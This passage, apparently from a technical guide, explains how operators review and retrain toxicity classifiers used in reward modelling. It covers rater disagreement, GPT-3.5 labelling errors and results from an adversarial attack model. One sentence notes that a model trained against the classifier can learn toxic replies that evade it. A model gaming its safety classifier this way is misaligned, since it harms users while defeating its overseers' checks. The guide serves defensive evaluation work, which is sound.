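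Human reviewers can recognise harm that all the classifiers miss, but only in the responses they read. If they read only the winning responses, they will never see a good answer that lost because it was wrongly scored as toxic. The sample they review should therefore include some pools in which the response with the highest helpfulness score lost because of its toxicity score. Reviewers can compare that response with the winner and judge whether the penalty was justified.

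Replacing the reviewers with a language model means that some toxic replies are missed again. Wen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to label training examples for their reward model, then checked the labels by hand and found that nearly 30% of the replies GPT-3.5 had labeled non-toxic were implicitly toxic.

Human raters also disagree, and not always because someone has made a mistake. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that a text can reasonably count as toxic or not, depending on its cultural context. The usual procedure makes each rater choose one answer and then combines the choices into a single correct label. Suppose that four out of ten raters find a reply toxic, two find it acceptable, and four think either answer is reasonable. If the last four all choose "not toxic", only 40% of the raters call the reply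 toxic. If they can select both answers, 80% accept "toxic" as a reasonable label. With a 50% cut-off, the reply is therefore labelled not toxic in the first case and toxic in the second, although the raters' opinions are the same.

Reasonable disagreement among reviewers about what is toxic affects the choice of an automatic judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial language models rate texts for toxicity and compared ways of picking the best one. The usual procedure picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for such disagreement. An operator can partly avoid this problem by letting reviewers mark more than one answer and keeping their individual ratings, but someone still has to decide what share of reviewers must object before a reply counts as toxic.

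The operator can also retrain the classifier on the errors that people find. Wen and colleagues collected 4,000 human-labelled toxic replies, half from GPT-3.5 and half from their attack model, and combined them with an older dataset called BAD. They compared the retrained classifier with one of the same type trained only on BAD.

| Share of toxic replies caught | BAD alone | With the new examples |
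|---|---|---|
| Older BAD dialogues | 75% | 78% |
| GPT-3.5 | 36% | 82% |
| Attack model | 10% | 79% |

When retrained without examples from the attack model, the classifier still caught 72% of that model's toxic replies, so it had learned something more general than how to recognise one source. But even after training on thousands of similar replies, it missed about a fifth of the toxic replies from both models. If the operator keeps training the base model against the new classifier, the base model can learn to produce the kinds of toxic replies that the classifier misses. *Optimus* (2025), a paper on limiting toxicity when developers fine-tune chatbots, reports an average F1 of 90.3% for its best classifier but warns that performance will probably decline as toxic language changes.

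These results also measure only how much toxicity the classifier caught. A classifier can catch more toxicity by flagging more text of every kind, including text with dialect, identity terms or quotations. After retraining, the operator should repeat the false-alarm tests on harmless responses and then set λ again.
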